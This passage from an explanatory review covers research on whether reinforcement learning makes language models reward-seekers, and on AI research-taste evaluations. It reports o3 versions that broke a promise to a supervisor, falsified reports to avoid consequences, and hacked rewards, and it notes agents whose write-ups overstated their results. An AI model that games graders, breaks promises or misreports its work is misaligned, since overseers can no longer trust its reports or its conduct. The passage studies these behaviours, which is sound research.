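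To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions favored the grader more over users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences between those other parties changed much less. The evidence for a growing preference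 for the grader was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
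|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

This experiment bears more directly on the question of the parcel robot's switch than the cheating rates do. No grader had ever rewarded either copy according to the preferences in the documents. The two copies had the same history of rewards, so a fixed habit from that history would have produced the same behaviour in both. They differed in their information about what would be rewarded, and the late version acted on that information. The Obelisk Team had obtained a comparable result when it changed only the reward in its agent's imagined trials.

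The comparison has limits. The late version of o3 already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The belief that graders reward finishing therefore did not produce a new strategy, and the opposite belief suppressed an old one. The model could also have a broad habit of doing whatever graders like, which would explain the results even if it never compared plans. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers both possibilities, since it requires only that the model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account, notes that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow rule of thumb without considering the grader.

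The two seem to be related. Researchers at Redwood Research trained two open models to hack rewards. The average grader gap for one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or variety, but one failed replication is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

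### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers one possible explanation. It introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward.

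A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own successful habit, which is useless elsewhere, while reasoning about the grader works in all of them. At the start, the habits are 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Each round of training takes place in one environment and doubles the weight of whatever succeeds there, and the developers can run only 20 rounds in total.

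| Environments | Times each habit doubles | Times grader reasoning doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Habit still 1,000 times as common |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equally common |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | Grader reasoning 33 times as common |

With a single environment, the habit stays ahead because both strategies double equally often. With four environments, only a quarter of the training strengthens each habit, while all of it strengthens reasoning about the grader.

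*Physics of RL* explores how much variety this takes in an earlier toy model. The rarer the reasoning is initially, the more varied the training must be before it becomes dominant, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. For instance, if a tendency ten times rarer needs four times the variety, one a hundred times rarer needs about sixteen times.

An important gap in the argument is that understanding what the user wants and doing it also works in many environments, so varied training should favour that too. This behaviour and reward-seeking earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, and there reward-seeking earns more. How much varied training favours reward-seeking over doing what the user wants therefore depends on how often graders are wrong and on which tendency the model starts with.

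This also makes Gray Swan's results harder to interpret. A model may rarely cheat because it has learned to do tasks as intended, or because it seeks reward and expects graders to penalise cheating. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model recognised their kind of test and chose what the user preferred because it expected graders to reward that.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

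If these agents can find shortcuts by prediction, they should be able to find useful strategies with fewer trials. Research is a good place to look for this ability, because a scientist who predicts well can skip experiments that would yield little information.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight new, open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours on an H100, an AI processor, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

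The result is a multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half the experimental computing that the best experts needed. Its cost per run was about one-thirtieth of an expert's average.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. That is a factor of 16 in a year instead of 1.8. The models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores if further experiments bring small gains. For example, if doubling the amount of computing adds only 5 points to a score, a model that scores 10 points higher than an expert with the same computing needs only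 a quarter as much to match the expert's result.

Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to find a new way to train models. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper on this method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

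Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had learned of the method from their training data, so recalling it may have helped them, but they may also have been better researchers. It is hard to tell whether an agent discovered a method itself when its training text may have described it. The same problem arises with cheating, since people have described many tricks for passing tests.

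*IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by comparing models' research proposals with papers that appeared later. Six models used the literature available in 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but did far worse on the specific approaches. The score measures similarity to what people did, so a good idea that no one pursued would lower a model's score.

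These results suggest that the agents are better at choosing the next experiment on a given problem than at finding an approach that nobody has described to them. In TasteVal, the agent could use the result of each experiment to correct its predictions before running the next. In Epoch AI's test, the agents could also run experiments, but first they had to think of a method worth trying. Comparing the same agent with and without an accurate simulator would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from predicting results and how much from coming up with ideas.
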